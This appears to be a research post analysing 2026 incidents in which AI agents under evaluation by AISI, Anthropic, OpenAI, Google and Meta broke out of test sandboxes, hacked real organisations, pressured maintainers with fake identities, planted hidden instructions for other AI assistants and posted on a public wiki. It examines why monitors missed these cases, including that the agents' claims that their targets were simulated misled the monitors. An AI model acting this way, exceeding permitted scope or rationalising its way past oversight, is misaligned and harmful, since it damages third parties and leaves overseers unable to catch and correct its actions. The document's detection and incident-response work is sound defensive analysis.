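Much of the activity was part of the attempt to insert malicious code into the open-source project. The agent researched the maintainers, invented identities to pressure them, and sent files and messages to real people. It also planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. In a separate run, an agent put a malicious installer into 145 GitHub repositories and left its access token in public, where agents in three other runs found and used it. One of those agents, Sol, also registered accounts with outside providers and exposed a server containing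 attack code to the internet. OpenAI reports no evidence that any real outside system queried the server. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

Most of this involves very little data. The sizes below are rough estimates, since AISI's post gives none.

| Action | Likely upload | A more useful signal |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing a change to someone's code | Kilobytes | The agent posts to a project outside its task |
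| Posting support from a fake account | Kilobytes | One run signs in to several accounts |
| Using a token left by another agent | Kilobytes | The operator did not issue the token to this run |
| Making a server reachable from outside | Almost nothing until somebody connects | The agent opens a connection to a service that exposes local servers |
| Filling 145 repositories | A few megabytes | The number of repositories changed |

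At 20 kilobytes each, even the 145 repositories would total only 2.9 megabytes, well below the example's threshold of 11.4 megabytes. A detector that counted write requests to GitHub would have a much better chance of detecting the upload. An upload spread over a whole day is also harder to detect than the same upload in one hour, whether or not the agent meant to hide it.

### One alert and ten runs

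AISI does not say how many of the 19 actions it found through the alert and how many through the later review, but its account of the investigation allows an estimate. The alert concerned one machine. Staff read that machine's run and found the malicious code proposal, the only action that AISI connects with the initial discovery. Over the following hours and days, AISI reviewed all 122 runs with automated scanning and expert reading. It mentions no second alert, so it apparently found the actions in the other nine runs only through stored records.

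One of those nine runs was Sol's, with two actions, and the other eight were by Mythos 5, with at least one each. So at least 10 of the 19 actions came from the wider review, and at most nine came from the run that raised the alert. This estimate assumes that AISI assigned each action to a single run. But AISI writes that the cases came mainly from one agent, with only "a handful" elsewhere, so some of the 19 may describe behaviour that several runs shared.

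Even in the first run, the alert showed only that data was leaving through Tor, and staff had to read the records to learn about the code proposal and the fake identities. The case therefore supports using monitoring and log review together. Monitoring gave AISI the chance to stop the agents while they were still active, whereas Anthropic, Google and Meta found breaches from other evaluations with internet access only after the tests had ended. But AISI would have missed nine of the ten runs involved if it had investigated only the run that triggered the alert.

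The review was feasible partly because the test was small. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* reports over 212,000 messages in the 122 runs, or about 1,740 per run. At ten seconds a message, one person would need almost 590 hours to read them all. False alarms would have been a minor problem because one run in 12 was a real case. A scanner with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would have a precision of about 89% on these runs, compared with 0.9% in the earlier example of a million runs a day.

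AISI also began auditing its older tests. By early August it had scanned about 40,000 earlier samples, containing almost four million messages, according to The Hacker News. The same 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 400 false alarms in those samples, and real cases might be much rarer than in the July test.

The agents' reasoning was weaker evidence than their actions. The Hacker News notes that AISI had summaries of the reasoning rather than the original text. In one summary, the Mythos 5 agent considered it more likely that GitHub was real, but in other passages it treated the setting as fictional. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later recreated the test in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly,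 that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers, and warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder. A monitor that accepted "this is only a simulation" as an explanation could have dismissed the most serious run.

This problem may grow. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that allow monitors to catch AI systems are weakening.

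### What the Institute changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised to make three changes before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring during the tests, and better test design. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes and could resume most of its evaluation work. It described the changes as the first phase of a longer programme.

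AISI's cyber tests no longer include internet access as standard, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms, and staff must now justify turning it on. AISI already had detailed network controls in all its other evaluations. The Hacker News reports that work on lists of approved sites for the cyber ranges had been waiting since April because AISI had prioritised building harder ranges.

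A list of approved sites would have blocked Tor and probably several of the other services the agents used. It would not by itself have prevented the code proposal, because GitHub is an obvious site to approve for downloading tools. To prevent that, the controls would have to let agents download from GitHub without letting them sign in or post. Blocked attempts also need to raise alerts, because otherwise a block on Tor would have removed the one signal that led AISI to the incident.

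In some runs, agents left the range after a mistake in the instructions led them to treat the task as impossible within the permitted limits. AISI has changed its test design to check that tasks are correctly specified and solvable. OpenAI's ExploitGym agents had also struggled with apparently impossible tasks. However, some of AISI's agents went out of bounds even with the right instructions, so apparently impossible tasks are only part of the explanation.

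As of August, AISI planned to have a second model review each proposed action during a test before the action runs. It acknowledged that this is difficult in a hacking test, where permitted and forbidden actions both look like attacks. The number of actions adds to the difficulty. If half of the roughly 1,740 messages in a run are actions and the reviewer wrongly blocks one in 1,000, about 58% of ordinary runs will have at least one mistaken block. The reviewer should make fewer errors if it checks whether the target is inside the range's network rather than whether the action looks malicious. AISI had already written down which networks were in scope for this test.

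## Anthropic, Google and Meta: breaches found after the tests had ended

Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta broke into real organisations during hacking tests run by Irregular, a company in Tel Aviv that tests AI models before release, and nobody noticed at the time. The companies believed these tests had no connection to the internet, but a configuration mistake had left one open. Anthropic's oldest case dates from January 2026, and the company found it in August. By comparison, the UK AI Security Institute noticed what its agents were doing within three days.

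### What the agents reached

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, covers three incidents, and Anthropic added a fourth, from January, in an assessment published on 9 September. As at AISI, the agents had to break into a simulated target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

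| Model | What went wrong in the test | What the agent did outside it | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (January) | The agent cut off its own target by mistake, and its command to give up failed | Took administrator control of an outside machine and read one person's data | The agent used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional target had almost the same name as a real company | Copied user data and, in the worst run, deleted an account | In the worst run, the company's server stopped responding |
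| Claude Mythos 5 | A document in the test named a software package that did not exist | Published a malicious package under that name, then used credentials leaked by a security company that ran it | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | The target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems | The agent recognised a real company and stopped |

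The shared name also affected other companies' models. According to OpenAI, its model broke into a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name, then used credentials it found to operate the site. Google's Gemini guessed a password at a company with the target's name. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Gemini also searched the web for the name and found public code repositories containing credentials for other companies' systems. Meta has said less, but The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* quotes its statement that a model exploited a vulnerability in an outside service, and cites a press report that the model also altered the victim's internal environment.

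The number of victims is uncertain because the companies' counts may overlap. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that models from several customers targeted the same real domain. It also traces the whole issue to a single test scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. The discrepancy matters because a search of old records limited to the scenario with the shared name could have missed the malicious package and the internal model's intrusion.

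### When each company knew and when it spoke

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own hacking tests on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all of the tests that day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. It identified the three incidents on 24 July, and on 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to contact the victims. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also got out of a test. OpenAI therefore probably learned of this case because its own disclosure had prompted Anthropic's review.

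| | Anthropic, first three | Anthropic, January case | OpenAI | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | April at the earliest | January | No date given | No date given | May |
| First signal | 23 July | August | 29 July | By 5 August | July |
| Recognition | 24 July | August | 29 July | By 5 August | July |
| Containment | None during the runs | None | None reported | None reported | None; the model stopped by itself |
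| Notification of victims | From 27 July | By 9 September | By 4 August | No date given | By 18 September |
| Public statement | 30 July | 9 September | 4 August | 5 August | 18 September |

Anthropic published its first account six days after recognising the breaches, and OpenAI published its own six days after hearing from Irregular. Google had known since July but said nothing publicly for at least seven weeks. Meta and Google confirmed their incidents only after newspapers had reported them. Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* reports that Google thought disclosure was unnecessary because the model's safety mechanisms had eventually stopped it. This may be a reasonable judgement about the model, but Google's silence kept other companies from learning about a fault in a testing service they might also use. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source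 of ‘misconfigurations’* had already reported in early August that Irregular listed Google as a customer.

How Google found out is less clear. The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* reports Google's claim that it detected the incidents in July, but Qazinform writes that Irregular informed Google at the end of the month. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* also says that Irregular notified AI developers in late July. Google may be counting Irregular's notice as its own detection.

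Only Anthropic has described its search in any detail. It worked with Irregular and used AI agents to review 141,006 test runs. OpenAI relied on Irregular's investigation, and Irregular also told Meta about its breach (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). In their first statements, OpenAI, Meta and Google did not say how many records had been searched or whether people or models had searched them.

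### Why no live alert fired

Nobody watched for outgoing traffic because it wasn't expected. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic does not give the sample size, but a small sample would probably have missed the three incidents that involved only one run each.

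The usual detectors would not have helped much in a hacking test. Irregular writes that existing tools also flag most of the legitimate attacks, and that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Anthropic's first search found six real cases in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would have produced about 1,400 false alarms, and the real rate would probably have been far higher. When Anthropic tried the classifiers that block hacking requests in its public products, they flagged more than 40% of the turns in each of the first three incidents, including many turns before the agent had reached the internet, because the instructions alone were enough to trigger them.

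A live monitor that searched the agents' reasoning for an admission of wrongdoing would also have found very little. Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. The early Opus 4.6 never called anything simulated, but treated the machines it reached as part of the test.

Two models recognised that they had reached real companies and stopped, which should have been a clear warning. Gemini did so in May, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), but Google learned of it only in July. Apparently no alert was set up for when an agent decided to stop. Testers also cannot rely on agents to stop. When Anthropic replayed the internal model's run from the point where it had stopped, the model backed off within ten actions in only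 5.5% of replays.

The broken tests themselves would have been a more dependable signal. The early Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, and the internal model's target had disappeared. An alert for an unreachable target or a failed attempt to quit requires no judgement about whether an action is malicious. It might also have prevented the harm. When Anthropic gave the internal model a working way to abandon the task, the model always used it within four turns of finding its target gone.

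The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the activity either. One victim's user list contained entries such as "ctf@example.com" (CTF stands for capture the flag, the name for this type of exercise), which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left. A threat hunter reviewing new accounts might well have questioned such entries.

PyPI, the public registry for Python software, did much better. Its security systems removed Mythos 5's malicious package in less than an hour, though 15 outside systems had run it by then. The removal didn't lead anyone to Anthropic, probably because the agent had registered with a disposable email address. PyPI also had no obvious way to tell that the package came from a test.

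### One check on outgoing connections

An isolated test needs only one outside connection, to the API of the model being tested. A rule at the edge of the network could therefore trigger an alert for any other connection. The rule would raise very few false alarms, because even a harmless download would mean the isolation had failed.

Such an alert would have helped more in some incidents than in others. Anthropic numbers the actions in each run, so the time available to responders can be estimated. Mythos 5 reached the internet at action 30 and published its package at around action 1,400, out of 1,881. Even if this was one of the shortest runs, at 10 hours, and the agent worked at a steady pace, responders would have had about seven hours to stop it, compared with the one hour AISI needed.

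Opus 4.7 left much less time. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the agent found the real company at action 1,816 and began downloading users' email addresses at action 1,841. If the agent worked at a steady pace, those 25 actions took between 7 and 25 minutes. If it made no outside connection before action 1,816, an alert that needed a person to respond would probably have come too late. An automatic block would have prevented the download, and so would testing the connection before the run began.

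Where the check runs also matters. Going by Anthropic's descriptions, only Opus 4.7's machine had direct internet access. Mythos 5 got online with credentials it found in the exercise, while the internal model and the early Opus 4.6 went through other machines in the test environment. A tester who tried to open an outside website from the agent's own machine would probably have failed in three of the four incidents and concluded that the environment was sealed. A check at the outer boundary covers every machine, including those the agent is supposed to take over.

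Whoever sets up the rule also has to know that the test is meant to be isolated. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with its partner, and Irregular allows controlled internet access in some of its tests because real attackers use the internet. If Irregular's records had wrongly listed these tests as connected, a rule based on those records would have let the traffic through. The customer and the testing firm therefore need to check that their records agree on whether a test is meant to be isolated.

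### The missing January case

Anthropic's July search covered runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access. The AI agents running the search missed a set of transcripts that should have been included. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, and scanning them revealed the January incident. The search therefore appears to have failed in selecting records, before anyone had to judge whether a particular run was harmful.

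With the fourth incident included, the July search had found three of four known incidents, a recall of 75%, or six of seven runs, about 86%. These are upper limits, because nobody knows how many cases remain undiscovered. The search covered 141,006 runs, but its recall can't be judged from its size without knowing how many relevant records were left out. Network logs of all connections leaving Irregular's test environment would have pointed to the missing runs, provided that somebody had recorded the connections and kept the logs since January.

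Anthropic used agents for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The choice is defensible, since it let the company start contacting three victims within four days of beginning the review. But the victim of the January intrusion wasn't contacted until at least August. The agent had changed settings on that victim's system to make it easier to get into, and the system may have stayed that way until then.

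Anthropic then ran a second, much wider search of about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, tests unrelated to hacking and sub-agent logs. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. OpenAI's later review of its agent records was far larger.

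Finding all four again is encouraging but weak evidence of high recall. A search that misses half of all cases would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic knew what these four looked like when it designed the search. Anthropic's wording also does not rule out less serious cases. The first scan could find only addresses that appeared in a transcript, so it may have missed those that a program contacted by itself.

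Anthropic's tests of its monitors show that starting with addresses was nevertheless a good choice. Its offline monitor, which reviews transcripts after the event, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the agent's talk of a simulation led it to classify the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the rate rose to about 50%. When Mythos 5 itself saw each tool result separately, it judged 79% of them to come from real systems, whereas in the original run it had clearly done so for only about 1%.

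Removing the reasoning can make the monitor miss some incidents. It caught the internal model's incident only because the agent had described the harm in its reasoning, and probably would have missed it from the actions alone. Reviewers would do better to run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and check anything flagged in either run. This would produce more false alarms, but reviewers have more time to deal with them in a retrospective review.

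Anthropic's staff had also relied too heavily on the agents' reasoning. In July the company wrote that the agents attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation, and it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September it withdrew its stronger claims about what the agents had believed. It now thinks their reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue.

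### Changes at Anthropic and Irregular

Anthropic paused external hacking tests of unreleased models, and briefly its internal ones, while it added new controls. The main one is a classifier that watches for agents aggressively probing their sandbox or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. In Anthropic's tests, its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents, but the company built them after the incidents and gives no false-alarm rate.

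Ending the task is wiser than only refusing an action or warning the agent. In replays, a reminder to stay within the named systems stopped Mythos 5 immediately 90% of the time if it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% if it came three turns earlier. Another Anthropic classifier, which refuses single actions but lets the agent carry on, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions, and the model often responded by trying something similar.

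Anthropic has also extended its offline monitoring to nearly all internal use of agents. A review of recent internal tests found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, but no case in which this compromised outside systems.

Outside testers of unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now follow similar rules. By default, Anthropic wants the model's API to be the only connection, and testers must verify this before every evaluation. They must also confirm that the task is solvable, and use a live monitor that is given the test's scope and can end the run. Prompts should tell the agent not to access the internet rather than claim that it has no access. An instruction remains valid even if the isolation fails, and it gives the monitor a rule to enforce.

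Irregular disabled the affected test and reviewed the relevant logs. It is expanding manual review of what models do during tests, and has set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans to document each test's settings more clearly with customers and to recheck fictional names before each run, in case someone has since registered a matching domain. Rechecking names would have helped with the shared name, but not with the malicious package or the internal model's scan of neighbouring machines.

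Outsiders have little information for judging these changes. The Record, a security news site, quotes a critic named Woodward, who objects that Irregular's post lacks dates, the names of those responsible for the repairs and criteria for checking them. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he said. Irregular has promised a white paper on how to run such tests safely.

Anthropic has agreed to an outside investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks with the option to extend. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. METR has broader access than it had at OpenAI and could use it to look for more missing transcripts, which is how the January case came to light.

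## OpenAI's review of 50 petabytes of agent records

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI began searching its stored records for anything else its agents had done without permission. This is the largest known retrospective review of agent activity. The records come to about 50 petabytes, or 50 million gigabytes, and OpenAI is working back through them month by month. By 26 September 2026 it had notified more than 100 organisations, including Australian government bodies whose websites its agents had entered in June.

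### How the question widened

The first results concerned the same incident. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reported on 30 July that the agents had also used publicly exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's models had scanned over 7 billion logs by early August. The work had taken 3 million hours on GPUs, the chips that run AI models.

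OpenAI then changed what it was looking for. It first understood the intrusion mainly as a security issue, according to its page *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, which it updates as the review proceeds. It now also sees the intrusion as a case of misalignment, meaning that the models solved hard tasks in ways their developers did not want. A search for break-ins would miss some misaligned behaviour, such as agents posting material on other people's websites, which OpenAI calls "agent spam". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Reviewing Its Agents' Activity Costs Over $500,000 a Day* (2026), which relays a report in the Guardian, says OpenAI is now searching for websites that its models reached and altered, and for anything the models did with passwords, API access or similar secrets.

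Because OpenAI had stored its agents' records, it could define agent spam as a category in September and search the spring's records for it. No alert for agent spam could have fired in the spring if nobody had yet thought of the category. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that the review also found agents had sent some of OpenAI's own training and evaluation data to outside services, and that OpenAI had to remove user images from hosting sites. Analysts who looked only for damage to other organisations' systems could easily have missed this.

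### Reading at a rate of 66 million years

OpenAI illustrates the scale with a single reader who takes in 240 words a minute and never sleeps. If the records were all plain English text, this person would need about 66 million years. The figure is correct if an average word takes up six bytes, which is roughly five letters and a space:

- 50 petabytes ÷ 6 bytes per word = about 8.3 million billion words
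- 240 words × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 365.25 days = about 126 million words a year
- 8.3 million billion ÷ 126 million = about 66 million years

The amount of reading could be much smaller than 50 petabytes. Agent records often contain images, program output and many copies of the same text, because a model usually receives the earlier part of its session again at each step. But if OpenAI compresses the records, they hold more text than their size suggests.

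Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* describes how the company reviews the 50 petabytes of records. A broad search comes first, then three AI review passes narrow down the results, and human investigators look at each remaining case. The work runs on about 7,000 GPUs. To finish in 180 days, each GPU would have to process about 460 kilobytes, or some 77,000 words, per second. That is probably too fast for a large language model, so the broad search presumably eliminates most records without any model reading them closely.

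*Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* (Kitson, 2026) and several other reports put the cost of the review at more than $500,000 a day. This is about $3 per GPU per hour, which is plausible because experts Fortune consulted in August valued the first 3 million hours at $4 million to $15 million, or $1.33 to $5 an hour. OpenAI expects the review to take months, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. At $500,000 a day, one month would cost $15 million and six months about $90 million. The company also plans to add computing power, so the daily cost may rise.

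The review costs little per run. OpenAI has described it as spanning "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If it covered two billion runs and cost $100 million in total, each run would cost five cents. Wijk and colleagues spent $400,000 on about 1,200 transcripts, or more than $300 each. They asked detailed questions about every transcript, and the price of credits may differ from OpenAI's own costs, but the average run in OpenAI's review still clearly gets only a tiny fraction of that attention.

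### The Medicare statistics portal

One of the most serious finds so far concerns Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. In June, an internal OpenAI agent was assigned to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into Services Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service between about 4 and 5 am Australian Eastern time on 19 June and retrieved both public and non-public data.

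OpenAI later told the agency that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file on the server. It had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept its access.

The agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Live monitoring should still have been easier here than in ExploitGym, where attacks are part of the work. An agent looking up public spending has no reason to run commands on a government server, so a rule against doing so would raise few false alarms in research tasks.

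OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, making the total delay 83 days. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the access to 18 June, which was still the date in the United States. Counting from that date to the Australian date of the email gives 84 days.

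The email went to an address where the public can report security flaws, and nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours. Staff began checking the claim on Monday 14 September and confirmed the flaw the next day. The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Albanese announced the breach on 24 September.

The 29 days OpenAI took to report the intrusion after finding it are the hardest part of the delay to justify. The volume of records can explain why OpenAI didn't find the intrusion until August, but not why it then waited to report it. The company's stated priorities don't explain the wait either, because it says it starts with cases in which its models may have bypassed someone's security controls. SiliconANGLE quotes OpenAI as saying that it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question"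 and reported it in research publications. That habit may have contributed to the delay, since OpenAI may well have lacked a quick procedure for warning a foreign government agency. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, OpenAI apologises and admits that it should have handled its response better.

The flaw was still open when Services Australia confirmed it, 88 days after the agent had used it and 34 days after OpenAI's team had documented the case. Anyone else who found it in the meantime could have used it too. If the agency had kept its logs for only 90 days, as Mandiant says many organisations do, the record of the intrusion would have expired on 17 September, two days after staff confirmed the flaw.

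Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, gave the first public assessment of the other three Australian government sites, which are run by the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the Victorian Department of Health and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. He said OpenAI's models had retrieved only public information from them, according to 24tv.ua's *AI-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий портал Австралії та отримав доступ до закритих даних*, a Ukrainian news report. Four days later, however, OpenAI's apology said its models had accessed Australian government websites "in ways they were not authorised to", and Zahn lists all four sites under that description. The failed attempt at the Institute does not fit Marles's account either. Officials who rely on early findings from an unfinished review should expect such corrections.

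### The New South Wales bushfire data

On 29 September, OpenAI found that agents had also accessed a New South Wales government website in June, along with historical non-public data on bushfires. After a 48-hour review, it informed the state government and the Australian Signals Directorate, the national agency for electronic intelligence and cybersecurity. The case became public on 2 October. According to Bot Mutiny, the website was the sixth Australian government site notified since September.

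| | Medicare statistics portal | New South Wales bushfire data |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 19 June, Australian time | June |
| First signal | By 12 August, in OpenAI's review | 29 September, in OpenAI's review |
| Recognition | By 12 August (OpenAI); 15 September (Services Australia) | Between 29 September and about 1 October |
| Containment | None reported for the agent; repairs under way by 14 September | None reported |
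| Notification | 10 September | About 1 October |

OpenAI reported the second case in two days, compared with 29 for the Medicare case. By then it had faced strong public criticism and knew whom to contact, so the Medicare delay probably owed more to priorities and procedure than to the difficulty of checking a case. But New South Wales still waited longer overall, between 93 and 122 days depending on when in June the access took place, because OpenAI took at least 91 days to find it. Even if OpenAI had sent a warning as soon as it found the access, many organisations' logs would already have expired.

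The Australian government has focused on how OpenAI reported the incident. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for science, technology and the digital economy, said that companies must report incidents promptly, fully and to the right place, and that OpenAI had not done so. A government taskforce is examining gaps in the law on reporting, enforcement and cyber defence, and whether OpenAI broke existing law. Government sources thought it unlikely that the company had. In September, ministers planned to introduce a bill on AI safety standards before the end of the year and pass it in early 2027. By December, Information Age was reporting that the government would introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027.

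Departments must also assess their old technology, which may be easier for agents to break into. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google were due to appear before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. OpenAI has offered Australia credits from its $1 billion Daybreak fund and is setting up its own taskforce, which is due to make recommendations by the end of 2026.

### What a notification establishes

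OpenAI notifies an organisation if a model bypassed its security controls without authorisation or affected the availability of its systems. It also sends a notice in doubtful cases, such as when it is unclear whether the data was meant to be public. According to Zahn, the company sorts its cases into five groups: bypassed access controls, use of exposed credentials, injection of queries or commands, access to the internal workings of running software, and agent spam. Governments and universities are among those affected, partly because research agents tend to look for authoritative sources.

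A notification therefore means that OpenAI has a record of activity that met these criteria. It gives the recipient a reason to investigate and perhaps a flaw to repair, but OpenAI stresses that it does not mean a model accessed private information or compromised a system. The News' *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* reports that the company had notified over 100 organisations "of being targeted". This goes further than the criteria, since an agent that slows down a website with too many requests may never have tried to break into it.

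The total is hard to compare with counts of intrusions because it may count a serious break-in and some unwanted posts as one organisation each. OpenAI has published anonymised summaries of the activity it found, but it tells organisations privately if they need to investigate, so outsiders can't easily sort the hundred organisations by severity. OpenAI says nothing it has found is as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion.

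Recipients also cannot treat the notice as a full account. OpenAI's statement that it "found no evidence" of access to patient records refers to its own logs, which show what the agent requested and what it received. Services Australia had to examine its server to find out whether the flaw was real. An organisation that has received no notice knows even less, because OpenAI may not have reviewed the records for the relevant month yet. The company expects to send more notices about events from months ago.

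### How many cases the search misses

OpenAI has described the size of its review in much more detail than its accuracy. Zahn's account of the 30 September update gives no false-alarm rate and no estimate of the share of real cases that the search finds. The Australian cases give only a hint of that share. By mid-August OpenAI had found activity at four government sites, and by early October it had notified six. If its first search covered all the relevant records, that search found at most two thirds of the sites now known. But the Guardian attributed the later discovery to the volume of data, which suggests that OpenAI hadn't read those records yet. A list of the months OpenAI has finished searching would help outsiders tell whether the search had missed a case or hadn't reached it yet.

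Several filters in a row keep false alarms manageable but can lose many real cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that two billion runs include 2,000 real cases. The broad search wrongly keeps 1% of the ordinary runs, about 20 million. Each of the three AI passes then wrongly keeps 5% of the ordinary runs it receives, which leaves 2,500. If each of the four filters also keeps 90% of the real cases, 1,312 of them reach the investigators. About a third of the runs the investigators read are real cases, which is excellent precision for such a rare event, but the filters have discarded the other 688 real cases, about a third of the total.

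If the three AI passes use similar models, their mistakes will overlap, so the search will miss fewer real cases but send investigators more false alarms than if the mistakes were independent. The first pass would still discard real cases that look harmless to this kind of model. Anthropic's offline monitor made such a mistake when it accepted Mythos 5's talk of a simulation.

OpenAI could read a random sample of the discarded runs to look for missed cases, but this check is weak when real cases are rare. If reviewers read 3,000 discarded runs and find no real cases, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 is real. In two billion runs, that would still allow for almost two million real cases. Hiding known cases among the records and counting how many the search finds would be more informative, as long as the cases are varied and the people who design the search haven't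 seen them. Outside reports are also useful, because a website's owner can find an agent's traces without knowing anything about OpenAI's filters.

Nobody outside OpenAI has checked the wider review in the way that METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face breach. Their investigation covered little beyond that breach (Fortune, 2026), so it left out the June access to the Medicare portal.

A search cannot find what is missing from the logs, and gaps in logs are easy to overlook. In November 2025, OpenAI split one of the services behind its API into smaller ones and set up one of them incorrectly. From then on, it lost some of the audit logs that its business customers rely on. A second fault had disrupted the monitoring of those logs, and OpenAI had no alert for a drop in their number. It opened an incident only on 19 February 2026, after customers complained. The audit logs are separate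 from the research records that OpenAI is now searching, but a similar gap in the research records would be even harder to notice because no customer is waiting for them. OpenAI could look for such gaps by comparing the number of runs it started each day with the number it has on file.

The logs also have to be kept until they are searched. In a letter of 4 August, state attorneys general (2026) in the US asked OpenAI to preserve all potentially relevant documents and data, including everything related to the Hugging Face intrusion. This should protect the records that OpenAI had not already deleted. It does not cover the logs of the organisations that the agents reached, most of which did not yet know that they had anything to preserve.

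## Outside researchers who found agents' traces on public sites

Some of the agents' activity was on public websites, where people without access to any developer's logs could find it. In late August 2026, independent researchers found thousands of posts that AI agents had left on DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki for programmers. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had written them. A security company also catalogued files that agents had stored in two public repositories while breaking into Hugging Face.

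### The hunt that led to DseWiki

Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, credit the find to Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a quantitative trader who became an AI researcher. Nobody had tipped them off, as Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, points out, and they were not auditing OpenAI's systems. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, quotes their description of the search, which followed the steps of an ordinary threat hunt:

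1. The hypothesis. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the researchers thought that other AI agents might have left traces on the open internet.
2. The data. They used websites that anyone can edit, along with public edit histories and server logs.
3. The query. They asked Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which types of software might accept changes from an agent that could only read the web. Its list included early wikis, and a follow-up question produced the name of UseModWiki, the old program that DseWiki appears to run on.
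4. The evidence. DseWiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade and then roughly 17,000 posts within six weeks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers used the edit history to rebuild pages that a moderator had deleted.
5. The attribution. Several clues pointed to OpenAI, though most of them were weak on their own.

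The query worked because it started from what a restricted agent could still do.

Agents made test edits on another wiki on 11 May and began posting on DseWiki on 24 May. A moderator noticed on 2 June and started deleting pages. In the week from 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits. They stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

The researchers believe the agents were doing timed web research tasks and used the wiki to pass answers to one another. In *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) quotes their view that the agents were supposed to read the internet but not write to it. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) instead says the setting was probably a test of hacking ability. Related posts on other sites were about cancer and crime statistics, which fits a research task better, but outsiders can only infer the task from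 the messages.

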